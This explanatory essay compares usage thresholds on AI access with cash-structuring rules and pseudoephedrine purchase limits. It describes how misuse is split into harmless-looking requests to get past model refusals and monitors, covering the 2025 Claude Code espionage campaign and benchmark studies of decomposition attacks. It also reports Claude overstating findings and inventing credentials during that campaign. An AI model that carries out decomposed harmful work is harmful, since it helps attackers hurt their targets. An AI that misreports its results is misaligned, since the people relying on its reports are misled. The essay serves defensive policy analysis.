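# Can usage thresholds on AI access stop misuse that has been split into small harmless pieces?

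## What a usage threshold does and how splitting gets around it

A usage threshold is a set amount of a good or service above which a seller refuses a customer, checks who the customer is, or reports the sale. Governments have put thresholds on cash, cold medicine, and other precursors, which are chemicals with lawful uses that are also ingredients of illegal drugs or explosives. Companies that sell access to artificial intelligence (AI) models also cap what one customer may use. All of these controls are vulnerable to *splitting*, in which someone who wants more than the set amount divides the order into pieces that each stay under it or look harmless. The older controls have a long record that can help us judge whether thresholds on AI access can stop split misuse.

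Pseudoephedrine, a decongestant in many cold and allergy medicines, is also a precursor of methamphetamine, so US law limits how much of it one person may buy. *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes how methamphetamine makers got around the limit. They recruited groups of people to buy the legal amount at several shops, where each buyer looked like an ordinary customer with a cold, and then pooled the boxes.

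*Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi et al., 2025) describes a similar case involving AI. Fraudsters seeking remote jobs under false identities asked a language model to draft cover letters and answer interview questions, as honest applicants do every day. The model complied with these requests, none of which asked for help deceiving an employer.

*Structured purchasing*, also known as smurfing, means splitting physical purchases among several buyers, shops or days. *Task decomposition* similarly means splitting a harmful AI task into requests that are each acceptable alone, then combining the answers. The difference is that a decomposed task has distinct pieces that are all needed. Someone committing job fraud needs both a cover letter and an interview answer, whereas a drug maker buying boxes of tablets just needs more of much the same thing.

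### The five parts of a threshold

Suppose a town council tries to reduce graffiti by banning anyone from buying more than six cans of spray paint a week. The town's four paint shops must record each sale and the buyer's identity card in a shared log, and must refuse to sell anyone a seventh can that week. Dan wants twenty-four cans by Saturday.

The council's rule has five parts: a unit to count (cans), a period (a week), a customer whose purchases are counted (the cardholder), sellers who share the count (the four shops), and an action when a customer goes over the limit (refusal). Dan can get his paint if the council leaves out any one of these parts.

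| Missing part | What remains of the rule | What Dan does |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Six "purchases" a week, of any size | Buys one crate |
| Period | Six cans per visit | Visits four times in an afternoon |
| Customer | A tally of cans with no names | Buys as he likes, since no clerk can tell his cans from anyone else's |
| Shared count | Six cans per shop | Visits all four shops |
| Action | A log and nothing more | Buys everything at the first shop, which duly records it |

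The counting period can also be too long. If the count never resets, the threshold stops Dan, but it eventually stops everyone who repaints garden furniture too.

With all five parts back in place, Dan can still get twenty-four cans by buying six himself and asking three friends to buy six each. The log is accurate and the shops obey it, but all the paint ends up in one garage. The problem is in the customer part, because the shops count cans by cardholder, while the damage to the town's walls depends on how much paint one group holds. The log doesn't record who handed cans to whom.

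Splitting takes effort, and a lower limit makes it harder. If a person needs a quantity Q and the limit is T per customer per period, the job takes at least Q/T full allowances. Dan needs 24 cans and the limit is six a week, so he needs four allowances, which he can get through four people in one week or by himself over four weeks. If the council cut the limit to two cans, he would need twelve allowances, and a dozen friends are harder to recruit and more likely to talk. The lower limit would also stop a parent from buying three colours for a go-kart in one week.

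### Structuring and smurfing in banking

The vocabulary of splitting comes from American banks. According to a 2024 GAO report, the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 led to a requirement that banks report large cash transactions to the government, and the Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 by regulation in 1972. A bank that takes in or pays out more than that in cash for one person in one business day must file a currency transaction report, but it need not refuse the transaction.

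The other parts are more carefully drafted than the council's. Under *Aggregation*, the counting rule in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), a bank must treat several cash transactions as one if it knows that they are "by or on behalf of any person" and together exceed $10,000 in a day. All its domestic branches count as one bank, and weekend deposits count toward the next business day's total. "On behalf of" covers a courier's transactions if the bank knows whom the courier is acting for.

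*Currency Transaction Reporting*, a 2003 ruling by the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), shows how much depends on that knowledge. A customer gave $7,000 in cash to one agent of a money transmitter and $7,000 to another on the same day, to be sent to the same recipient. Neither agent knew about the other transaction, but the parent company knew about both, so FinCEN ruled that the company had to file a report. If the agents had worked for two unconnected companies, each company would have recorded only $7,000 and would not have had to file.

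Launderers exploited that gap by hiring couriers to make deposits. By March 1985 *Business Week* was calling them "smurfs", in a passage quoted in A Way with Words' dictionary entry *smurfing*. The name came from the small blue cartoon characters, who seemed endless in number. Tellers had become suspicious of deposits just under $10,000, so the usual deposit was falling to $7,000 and even $5,000, which meant more trips for the same money. A federal prosecutor in Florida told the magazine that New York saw very little smurfing because "the lines are too long".

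Congress then made the splitting itself a crime. It enacted the U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* on 27 October 1986, and the ban took effect three months later. Nobody may structure a transaction, or help to structure one, to evade the report. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or ten if the offender is breaking another federal law at the same time or the structuring is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than $100,000 in twelve months. The ban applies even if the cash was obtained legally.

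FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements* (2025) sets out a very wide regulatory definition of structuring. A person can structure alone or with others, in any amount, at one or more institutions, on one or more days. The smurfs relied on the limits of the counting rule, which covers only totals above $10,000 at a single bank on a single day. The definition of structuring has none of these limits, but the prosecutor has to prove the person's purpose, which a teller's terminal cannot detect by adding up transactions.

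Banks therefore also have to look for patterns below the reporting threshold. Congress required reports of suspicious activity in 1992, according to FinCEN's timeline. Today a bank must file one when transactions total at least $5,000 and it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that they were designed to avoid the cash report. There is no fixed number of days over which a bank should compare deposits. FinCEN's *Suspicious Activity Reporting (Structuring)*, a 2005 ruling, responded to a letter that raised this question. Twenty years later, FinCEN and four banking regulators still said that the extent of monitoring should match each institution's risks.

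The same regulators said in 2025 that transactions near $10,000 do not by themselves require a report. FFIEC's *Appendix G*, part of the manual for US bank examiners, gives the example of a customer who deposits $9,900 in cash on Monday and $9,900 on Wednesday. The bank should check the account's history and what it knows about the customer before concluding that this is structuring, because a restaurant with steady takings could make the same two deposits. Watching for such patterns takes staff time and produces suspicions rather than findings. Structuring remains among the crimes that banks most often report suspecting.

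The $10,000 reporting threshold has not changed since 1972. GAO calculated that if it had risen with inflation, it would have been about $72,880 in 2023, and banks would have filed at least 90 per cent fewer cash reports in every year since 2014. Law enforcement agencies consult only a small percentage of the reports. In July 2026, lawmakers from both parties urged FinCEN's director to raise the threshold (Roland, *US FinCEN chief pressed by lawmakers of both parties*, 2026). In September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the department was working on higher thresholds that would account for how long a bank has known its customer (PYMNTS, *Treasury Rethinks AML Rules for Banks That Know Their Customers*, 2026).

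In a few places the government has lowered the reporting threshold instead. Orrick's *FinCEN reissues geographic targeting order for money services businesses along southwest border* (2026) describes an order for certain businesses in parts of eight counties in Texas and New Mexico. Until 1 March 2027, they must report cash transactions of $1,000 or more and verify the identity of people who make certain transactions. A launderer with $100,000 can stay under the ordinary threshold with ten deposits, but would need more than a hundred to stay under this one. The businesses must also report a customer who wires $1,500 in cash to a relative.

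### Accounts, APIs and open-weight models

An AI provider has some of the means a bank has to enforce a threshold, and in some respects it has more. When a model runs on the provider's own computers, customers reach it through a chat page or through an application programming interface (API), which lets their software send requests and receive answers. Requests generally arrive under an *account*, the record that links a customer's login, payments and past use. The account serves the same purpose as the identity card in the paint shop. The provider can count requests or tokens (the short chunks of text that a model reads and writes) by the minute or the month, and it can refuse, slow down or investigate an account that goes over the limit. Unlike the paint shop, which has no record of what Dan plans to write on the wall, the provider can also keep the text of the requests.

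One person can open several accounts, and a company's single account may carry requests from thousands of its own users. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a *linkable group*, a set of requests that the provider can associate with one another, from an *access coalition*, a party that can pool all the answers it receives. Dan and his friends were four linkable groups and one access coalition. *Account linkage*, the provider's ability to tell that several accounts serve the same person or group, makes linkable groups match access coalitions more closely.

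Banks have an advantage over AI providers here because cash that smurfs have scattered often comes back to a bank. It sometimes returns as a bundle of money orders, which examiners know to check for consecutive serial numbers or matching handwriting. An attacker can combine a model's answers on their own computer, where the provider can't see them.

With an *open-weight model*, there is no seller to count requests. The developer publishes the model's parameters, the numbers set in training that determine how it responds, and anyone with suitable hardware can run a copy without the developer seeing any requests. Such models can also help an attacker split up misuse of other models. In a scenario that Brown and colleagues study, the attacker runs a weaker model without safeguards on a local machine and has access to a stronger model that refuses harmful requests. The attacker asks the stronger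 model innocent-looking questions and has the weaker one assemble the answers. To catch this, the defender in the scenario needs each user to have a stable account so that it can keep a history of their requests.

### Harm by quantity and harm by combination

*Harm by quantity* grows with the amount that one person or group collects. If a group's buyers collect the amounts q₁, q₂, …, qₙ of a precursor, a serious offence becomes possible once q₁ + q₂ + … + qₙ reaches some quantity Q. Only the total matters, because grams of the precursor are interchangeable, whichever shop they came from.

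*Harm by combination* comes from several different things that matter only together. The attacker needs every answer in some set, so adding up amounts does not measure progress. Sun and colleagues define their test tasks so that no single request is enough to complete the task, but the combined answers are. Getting the same answer twice adds nothing, and a missing answer may leave the rest useless unless the attacker can get it elsewhere.

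This distinction doesn't quite match the one between chemicals and software. A cap on messages hampers a swindler who wants a hundred thousand scam messages, much as the cap on cans hampered Dan, and an explosive may need more than one precursor. Many real projects involve both kinds of harm.

Thresholds were designed for harms that depend on quantity. The cash report, the limit on cold medicine and the council's rule are all based on two assumptions. The first is that a small amount does little damage, so a seller can let it pass without questions. The second is that anyone planning something serious will have to buy noticeably more than other people, or go to the trouble of organising others to buy.

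Misuse that has been split into harmless pieces can take only a few requests. The 91 benchmark tasks that Sun and colleagues assembled call for 365 separate pieces of work, or about four per task. A real project might take hundreds of requests, perhaps enough for volume to become a clue. But an ordinary programmer can send four requests in a few minutes, and a cap low enough to interrupt them would make the service useless to nearly all paying users. To identify the four requests that belong to a harmful task, a provider would have to know their content and who was going to combine the answers, and a usage total includes neither.

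## Why a harmful AI task can be divided into requests that look harmless

Task decomposition helps someone misuse an AI model only if four conditions hold:

1. The model refuses the whole task. Otherwise the person can simply ask for it.
2. The person can't do the task without the model.
3. Ordinary users also ask for each of the pieces, so the provider can't refuse a piece without refusing them too.
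4. The person can combine the answers where the provider can't see.

Researchers who test defences build these conditions into their tasks. Sun and colleagues admitted a task to their benchmark only if the protected model refused it as a whole, the attacker's own model failed at it, and each piece was acceptable on its own. The attacker's model has to fail because blocking the strong model's answers protects nobody if a weak model on the attacker's laptop can do the job. Sun and colleagues also collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of work, about thirty for each piece. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) uses very similar conditions for a separate benchmark.

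Suppose Ruth works for a supermarket chain and wants to know where a rival will open its next store. Her company's AI research assistant refuses to compile reports on other firms' confidential plans. Ruth then asks it which towns have approved large retail buildings this year, where the rival is advertising for store managers, and which towns have just widened the road to their industrial estate. Builders, job hunters and lorry drivers ask such questions every day. Ruth compares the answers herself and finds one town on all three lists, which suggests that the rival will open there.

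Ruth split the job because the assistant would not write the report. She needed its help because she didn't have the twenty years in retail property that would have taught her which records to check. She didn't need to ask anything that only a competitor would ask, such as what the rival had bid for a particular plot, so the assistant missed a request that could have led it to stop her. She compared the three lists in a notebook, so the assistant never had all three together.

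### Tasks that do not divide well

Some tasks can't be completed with answers alone. To make a violin, someone with correct answers to two hundred questions about violin making still needs seasoned spruce, sharp tools and the skill gained from a few failed attempts.

A rocket programme in northern Yemen also needed materials and skill. According to *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, engineers there used Claude to write guidance software and split the work across many sessions. Splitting the work could get them software but not the hardware, which they already had and knew how to work with. They test-fired a rocket, the test apparently failed, and within hours they returned to ask Claude why.

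Other tasks are hard to divide because someone has to consider the whole task at once. An editor checking a long novel for contradictions will notice that a character who dies in chapter 3 sends a birthday card in chapter 41, but editors who each read only one chapter will miss it. Splitting lowered scores even on short questions when Brown and colleagues tried it on ones that a model was willing to answer whole.

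However, software can do some of the coordination that a long task needs. In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026), an open-weight model solved none of a set of difficult cybersecurity exercises alone, but 37 to 40 per cent of them when it coordinated stronger agents that each saw only part of the job. A long task is therefore easier to split than one that needs a workshop. More generally, Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt found in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (2025) that a strong model with safeguards and a weaker one without them can together do harmful work that neither does well alone.

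### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers were using its programming tool, Claude Code, to break into organisations' computer systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a handful of them.

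The hackers told Claude that they worked for cybersecurity firms and wanted help with defensive testing. Their own software gave Claude small technical tasks that each looked legitimate, tracked the whole attack, and gathered the results from many sessions. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the hands-on work and that humans stepped in for perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

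At the busiest point, Claude was making thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic had first announced "thousands of requests per second" and corrected the figure a day later. The correction matters for setting a threshold because several requests per second, though faster than a person can type, may well be normal for a company's software.

Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made things up. It reported login details that did not work and presented public information as a discovery. The hackers had to check everything, which Anthropic regards as an obstacle to fully automated attacks.

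Anthropic attributes the discovery to the "sustained nature" of the attack. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues add that the company identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions. Over the next ten days, Anthropic banned accounts as it found them and warned the organisations affected. Brown and colleagues point out that Anthropic did not say how the group spread its work across accounts, so nobody outside the company can tell whether a limit per account would have slowed the group down. The variety of the work would not have distinguished the hackers from less dangerous users, because *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) counted thirty hacking techniques in the campaign, about as many as dozens of those users had tried.

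The campaign only loosely meets the second condition. In CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, estimated that the same work would have taken about ten people. He said the hardest part was building the coordinating software, which humans did. A state can hire ten hackers, so Claude probably saved this group labour rather than giving it an ability it lacked.

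Outside experts complained about how little Anthropic had published. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US government's cybersecurity agency, wrote that it was still unclear which tasks the AI had sped up. It is also unclear how much dividing the work helped the hackers, because they lied about its purpose too.

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude had refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian operation that was building surveillance malware. The safeguards worked less consistently once the operation split the work across smaller sessions, though Anthropic gave no matching figure for those requests.

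### How much splitting helped in tests

Brown and colleagues measured how much splitting a harmful task helps by trying the same multiple-choice questions whole and in pieces. They had a model rewrite questions from an existing test to make them harder and more dangerous. They kept a question only if several strong models that were willing to answer agreed on the answer, a safety-trained model refused it, and weak models got it wrong in at least four runs out of five. About one candidate in a hundred met all three conditions. The resulting datasets contain 50 questions on biology and 15 on cybersecurity.

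A small open-weight model split the questions and assembled the answers for the attacker. The table compares the percentage of biology questions it answered correctly using the newer of two versions of the attack with the strong model's score when it received each question whole.

| Strong model | Whole question | Split question | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.3 | 50.6 | 49.3 |
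| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.0 | 46.0 | 43.0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15.0 | 65.6 | 50.6 |
| o3 | 31.3 | 68.8 | 37.5 |
| GPT-4o | 42.0 | 74.0 | 32.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64.7 | 82.0 | 17.3 |
| o3-mini | 77.7 | 81.2 | 3.5 |

The attacker could call the strong model at most twelve times per question, too few to reach any practical usage threshold.

Splitting generally helped most with the models that did worst on whole questions, mainly because they refused them. With o3-mini, which answered most of the questions whole, there was little to gain. But the table exaggerates the benefit, because a refusal counts as a wrong answer and even blind guessing does better than 1.3 per cent. Brown and colleagues therefore define *misuse uplift* as

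Δ = r_attack − r_weak

where r_attack is the share of tasks that the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and r_weak is the share that the weak model completes alone. When the small model did every step itself, splitting included, it scored about 28 to 33 per cent. Measured against that, GPT-5's answers were worth roughly 20 points rather than 49.

The strong models answered fewer than half of the pieces (48 per cent for GPT-5 and 42 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet), so many did not pass as harmless, but the attacker still gained from the answers. Brown and colleagues also tested Llama Guard, a separate filter made by Meta, and found that it had trouble telling pieces of dangerous questions from pieces of acceptable ones. Given one of each, it would rate the dangerous piece as riskier about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. Training the filter on examples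 from the same attack raised this to 76 per cent.

Splitting raised scores less on the cybersecurity questions, partly because the models refused fewer of them to begin with. Splitting also stopped helping when the attacker's own model was good enough. Qwen3-235B, a much larger open-weight model, scored 73 per cent on the biology questions with or without GPT-5.

Fifty multiple-choice questions can't show whether a person could act on the answers, and the models in the table are now more than a year old. Kothamasu and colleagues tested newer agents on 253 practical jobs, such as stealing data and falsifying records, in a simulated workplace with databases, file storage and chat. Six of the seven agents, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, refused 88 to 96 per cent of the jobs when they received them whole. When the researchers split the jobs into pieces, the same six refused at least one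 piece of only 6 to 17 per cent of them. They completed 43 to 68 per cent of the split jobs, compared with at most 3 per cent of the whole ones.

A weak model without safety training neither refused nor completed any of the jobs it was given whole. When the seven agents failed at a split job, they had usually made a mistake rather than refused. The more capable GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split jobs than the smaller GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. The researchers attributed this to overthinking.

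Kothamasu and colleagues designed their jobs to be divisible, and Brown and colleagues kept only the questions that passed their three filters. Neither set is a fair sample of harmful tasks, so we can't use the success rates to estimate what share of such tasks an attacker could split.

### How common split misuse is

The share of real AI traffic that consists of split misuse is unknown. Guru and colleagues studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They selected these accounts from a larger number of bans because the records were detailed enough to analyse. They gave no figure for total traffic, so the count can't be turned into a rate. They also sorted the accounts by hacking technique rather than by whether the users had split their work. Anthropic warns that the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse".

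Providers can report only the campaigns they catch, and they are more likely to notice a big campaign than a few questions from one careful user. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026), a study of attempts to copy a model by collecting its answers, found no quiet campaigns among the documented ones. The largest that Anthropic had reported involved more than 151 million exchanges in three months.

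Even in a known case, it can be hard to tell whether someone split up a task on purpose. Before a man set off a bomb in a vehicle outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025, he asked ChatGPT separate questions about targets, ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. Brown and colleagues treat this as an example of decomposition, but he may just have asked questions as they occurred to him.

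A provider can't determine from its logs alone whether separate requests are parts of one person's task. Sun and colleagues proved that two different situations can produce the same log. If three accounts each request one piece of a task, the log can look identical whether one person is combining the answers or the accounts belong to three unconnected people.

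## Purchase limits on pseudoephedrine and the buyers who stayed under them

American pharmacies have faced a simpler version of this problem since 2006, when national purchase limits on pseudoephedrine took effect. Their sales records can't show whether three customers all have colds or are all buying for one methamphetamine maker. A threshold should work better on cold medicine than on an AI model, since the harm depends on quantity, but methamphetamine makers evaded the limits by using several buyers who each stayed under them.

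### The federal limits of 2006

Oklahoma passed the first state law on retail sales of pseudoephedrine in 2004. It required customers to show photo identification and pharmacists to keep the medicine behind the counter and log every sale. More than thirty other states had followed by November 2005, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). Congress set national rules in the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005 (CMEA), which became law on 9 March 2006. The Drug Enforcement Administration's *CMEA General Information* (2006) gives the timetable.

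Since 8 April 2006, a shop may not sell a customer more than 3.6 grams of pseudoephedrine in a day, however many transactions the customer makes, and a customer may not buy more than 9 grams in 30 days. Mail-order sellers may send a customer at most 7.5 grams in 30 days and must confirm the customer's identity before shipping.

The rules for the shop counter followed on 30 September. Since then, a sale has gone like this:

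1. The clerk fetches the medicine from behind the counter or from a locked cabinet.
2. The customer shows photo identification and signs a logbook, giving a name, an address, the date and the time.
3. The clerk checks the name against the card and records the product and the quantity.
4. The shop keeps the entry for at least two years.

Anyone who enters false details risks a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison. The daily and 30-day limits still apply, and Reed (2025) lists them in *Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act (CMEA) Overview and Requirements*, a set of training slides for sellers.

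Congress set the federal limit high enough that it hardly restricts people with colds. Freeman, Talbert and Troske (2016), in *Impact of State Laws Regulating Pseudoephedrine on Methamphetamine Production and Abuse*, a white paper for state regulators, calculated that someone who took the maximum dose every day would need 7.2 grams in 30 days. The average box sold in 2011 held about 2 grams, so the limit allows roughly four boxes a month. Most people with a cold need one, so the limit also lets them buy several boxes they have no use for.

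The act left shops without a shared count of each customer's purchases, which is one of the five parts of a threshold. The daily limit binds the shop, which can check its own logbook. But the 30-day limit binds the customer, and a pharmacist with a paper logbook couldn't know what the customer had already bought at other shops.

### From paper logbooks to a shared log

Police could still add up the purchases afterwards. Detectives in Reno County, Kansas, went from shop to shop reading the logbooks, according to The Kansas City Star's *Database aims to foil meth smurfers* (2008). They arrested 32 people that April for exceeding the limit, and 100 more in a later sting. But police spent a great deal of time reading the paper records, and could catch buyers who broke the limit only after the boxes had left the shop.

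An *electronic purchase log* is a shared database that checks each sale against the buyer's earlier purchases. The main American one is the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which runs on software that Kentucky tried out in 2008. The clerk scans the customer's identity card, and the system adds the new purchase to those already recorded under that card at any participating shop in any participating state. If the total would exceed the federal limit, or a stricter state one, the clerk receives a message to stop the sale.

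The system also blocks customers who are too young and, in some states, those with methamphetamine convictions. Shop staff can override the block if they reasonably fear bodily harm, according to the Washington State Department of Health. Customers who don't know why a shop turned them away can look up their purchase history through a link on the Kentucky Office of Drug Control Policy's *Cold-Allergy Medication Restrictions* page.

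In 2011, shops in the eleven states that used NPLEx recorded 15,479,147 purchases and blocked 435,406 more, about 2.7 per cent of all attempts. By 2025, 38 states required shops to use it, and the log had blocked the sale of nearly two million boxes in the previous year, according to CHPA (2025), the trade association of the medicine's manufacturers. The manufacturers pay for the log and have campaigned against prescription rules, so they have an interest in its success.

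A blocked sale doesn't necessarily keep pseudoephedrine out of a meth lab. Some of the blocked customers were probably hay fever sufferers who had lost count of their purchases. Others may have been smurfs, who could send someone else into the same shop minutes later. The number of blocked sales also leaves out the purchases smurfs make within the limit, which matter most here.

A fall in blocked sales is also hard to interpret. *Evaluation of pseudoephedrine pharmacy sales before and after mandatory recording requirements* (Hattingh, Varsani and colleagues, 2016) covers 2.57 million requests in a similar log in Western Australia. Refusals rose by about 14 per cent a year while pharmacies could choose whether to use the log, and began to fall by about 20 per cent a year after it became compulsory in November 2010. The researchers regard the fall as a sign of success, but refusals would also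 fall if people buying for drug makers had learned how much they could ask for. Staff refused 0.9 per cent of requests overall and classed 2.2 per cent as "safety sales", meaning they handed over the product because they were worried about their own safety.

### Laboratory incidents before and after tracking

The American limits seemed to work at first. The number of methamphetamine laboratory incidents reported by police fell from more than 24,000 in 2004 to 6,951 in 2007. An incident is a seizure of a laboratory, a dump site, chemicals or glassware. Federal, state and local officials attributed the drop mainly to the sales restrictions.

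Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg estimated a smaller effect in a study that Freeman and colleagues summarise. Because states had passed their laws at different times, the researchers could compare states that had already restricted sales with states that hadn't. By their estimate, the laws reduced the number of laboratories by 36 per cent, about half the national fall.

By 2010 the count had risen back to 15,314, with the limits still in force. GAO looked at the three states that had used electronic tracking the longest: Oklahoma and Tennessee, which began in 2006, and Kentucky, which began in June 2008.

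| Year | United States | Kentucky | Oklahoma | Tennessee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 24,155 | 622 | 914 | 2,369 |
| 2005 | 17,866 | 616 | 329 | 1,751 |
| 2006 | 9,426 | 336 | 223 | 903 |
| 2007 | 6,951 | 310 | 114 | 603 |
| 2008 | 8,933 | 442 | 194 | 834 |
| 2009 | 12,971 | 743 | 784 | 1,494 |
| 2010 | 15,314 | 1,359 | 880 | 2,153 |
| 2011 | 13,530 | 1,758 | 1,006 | 2,326 |

Kentucky's count quadrupled in the three years after its log began. GAO concluded that tracking had not reduced laboratory incidents, partly because of smurfing. But the table doesn't show how many incidents there would have been without tracking.

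Production in small batches spread from about 2007, which complicates the count of incidents. Small laboratories made up more than 87 per cent of those seized from 2008 to 2011 for which police recorded a capacity. Ten people who each make a little of the drug at home can add ten incidents to the count while producing no more than one larger laboratory.

Small batches also make a threshold easier to get round, because a few relatives can supply all the allowances that one batch needs.

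Incidents also rose where there was no such log. Mississippi's count went from 182 in 2007 to 960 in 2009, and the state didn't adopt NPLEx until 2021. Something other than the log was causing the increase, though the log clearly wasn't enough to prevent it.

The counts also depend on what police find and report. Police had to report an incident only if the DEA paid for the clean-up, and the DEA had no money for this from February to September 2011, so the true figures for that year were probably higher. Until 2012, Tennessee's system recorded purchases over the limit without stopping them, so the state's rise from 903 incidents to 2,326 is weak evidence about a log that blocks sales.

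### The Tennessee ring

In 2012 a routine traffic stop led police in Tennessee to a group of at least eight people who had been buying pseudoephedrine with more than 70 false identity cards. Over nine months they obtained more than 664 grams. GAO reports that they bought the maximum amount on every card, and that the log blocked only one purchase, of 2.4 grams.

That single block stopped about 0.4 per cent of the pseudoephedrine the group tried to buy. Among all customers in the NPLEx states in 2011, the log blocked about 3.5 per cent by weight. The smurfs' share was lower, presumably because they kept careful count of their purchases, which people buying the drug for a cold generally don't do.

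The ring didn't need false cards to obtain this much. Tennessee then applied the federal limits, as Drug Topics' *Pharmacy tracking has not slowed Tennessee meth production* (2014) confirms. Nine months contain about nine 30-day periods, so eight people using their own names could have bought

8 people × 9 periods × 9 grams = 648 grams

without a single block. With more than 70 false cards, the ring obtained only about 16 grams more.

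GAO doesn't explain why the ring used false cards, but they probably helped it hide from investigators more than they helped it get past the limit. Spread over 70 cards, 664 grams comes to about 9.5 grams each, or roughly one month's allowance per card. If the same eight names had bought the maximum every month from January to September, an officer searching the log for heavy buyers might have noticed them. A name that appears with 9 grams and never again looks like a customer who was ill that month.

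A perfect identity check would have exposed all 70 cards, but the eight members could still have bought 648 grams under their own names. Providers who check the identities of AI users have to deal with both false names and real people working together.

### The price of an unused allowance

A limit on each buyer makes other people's allowances valuable. GAO found that a box bought for $7 or less could be resold for $30 to $100. A person who didn't need the medicine could use a genuine identity card to buy four boxes a month, which the law allowed, and resell them for a profit of roughly $90 to $370. Smurfing operations recruited buyers including students, elderly people, homeless people and people with mental disabilities.

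The public broadcaster KPBS (2011) reported that a detective in Phoenix found a ring of 100 people who bought boxes of pseudoephedrine and sold them to a few brokers for $25 to $30 each. A box typically cost $6 to $10 at the pharmacy, according to KNPR (2011). The buyers visited five to fifteen shops a day.

The resale trade is older than most of the tracking systems. In 2008, before NPLEx had spread beyond its Kentucky trial, The Kansas City Star reported that smurfs made an instant profit of $10 on each box. Salter, in *Meth thrives despite tracking*, an Associated Press investigation, nevertheless blamed electronic tracking for creating this market and wrote that the easy money had drawn thousands of new people into the methamphetamine trade.

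The Phoenix ring also shows how a shared log can restrict buyers. Someone who buys an average box at each of five shops passes the monthly limit in a day, and a log that blocks sales would stop most such buyers by the second or third shop. Under genuine names, each of the ring's buyers could then have collected only four boxes a month, instead of five or more a day.

That would have taken far more recruits, so the log makes smurfing less efficient and drug makers have to pay more for each box. The higher payments also give more people a reason to become smurfs, so Salter's complaint and the case for the log can both be right.

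### Blocking sales or recording them

When a customer tries to buy more than the limit, a log can either block the sale or allow it and record it for the police. Indiana and Tennessee both used logs that allowed and recorded these sales before they switched to NPLEx, which blocks them. Police in both states told GAO that the switch had made their work harder.

Buying over the limit is a crime. Under the old systems, each excess purchase gave investigators a name and grounds for an arrest or a search warrant, which could get them into a house they suspected contained a laboratory. Once NPLEx began blocking excess purchases, people who bought for drug makers kept buying within the limit and no longer stood out. The police had to find some other way to identify them, which took longer and needed more officers.

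The old leads also had a drawback, because each began with pseudoephedrine that had already left the shop. If the police followed up quickly, they might find a whole laboratory. If they were busy, the log did nothing to stop the ingredients from getting there. Recording purchases is therefore only as useful as the investigations that follow, whereas blocking them works even if nobody reads the log.

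Refusing a sale also immediately alerts the buyer that they have reached the limit, so they can stop or send somebody else. If a sale over the limit goes through, the buyer may suspect nothing until the police arrive. Similarly, an AI provider that notices suspicious use can refuse the request immediately or let the account continue for a while to learn more.

NPLEx still helps investigators who already have a suspect. A drug task force in Tennessee used it to set an alert for a person with a history of methamphetamine activity. The task force got an email when that person next bought pseudoephedrine, and officers found that the buyer had sold the box to a methamphetamine maker in Mississippi. In Iowa, officials used the records to estimate how much a suspect had diverted and to identify shops that might have video of the purchases.

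Other officers told GAO that they found suspects through informants, telephone hotlines, complaints and traffic stops rather than through the logs. They turned to the logs for evidence once they had found a laboratory.

False identities make that evidence less useful. If the buyer gave a false name, a prosecutor has to prove who was at the counter. The advisory board of a national methamphetamine initiative told GAO that prosecutors had come to prefer having eyewitness accounts and police surveillance before filing charges. Gathering these takes much of the labour that the electronic log was supposed to save.

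### Later evaluations and lower limits

Despite these problems, the log has clear advantages over paper. It enforces the individual limit across shops and state lines, and it gives prosecutors records they once had to collect by hand. People with colds can still buy the medicine without a prescription. The states pay nothing because manufacturers cover the running costs, although GAO warned in 2013 that manufacturers might not do so forever. According to CHPA, Mississippi became the first state, in 2025, to require contributions from every manufacturer that sells the medicine there.

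Evaluations of the log on its own have been disappointing. In *Pharmaceutical sales of pseudoephedrine*, Mazerolle, McGuffog and colleagues (2016) examined sixteen years of monthly police data from Queensland, which introduced the first Australian log in November 2005. Recorded production incidents fell afterwards, but the drop could easily have been due to chance (p = 0.15). Possession incidents didn't change significantly. Supply and trafficking incidents rose, which could mean more trafficking or better detection by police.

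Roche (2017), in *Commentary on Mazerolle et al. (2017)*, doubted that the log was still worth its cost now that most of Australia's crystal methamphetamine came from abroad. The country's health system bears most of that cost.

*Methamphetamine Production in Tennessee* (Mattson, 2014), a report for the state legislature, found no substantial fall in incidents since the state joined NPLEx in 2012. Sources disagree even on the direction of change between 2011 and 2012. WBBJ's *Pharmacy tracking doesn’t decrease meth labs* reported that the state comptroller's office had more laboratory seizures in 2012 than in 2011, while the DEA figures show a fall from 2,326 to 1,707.

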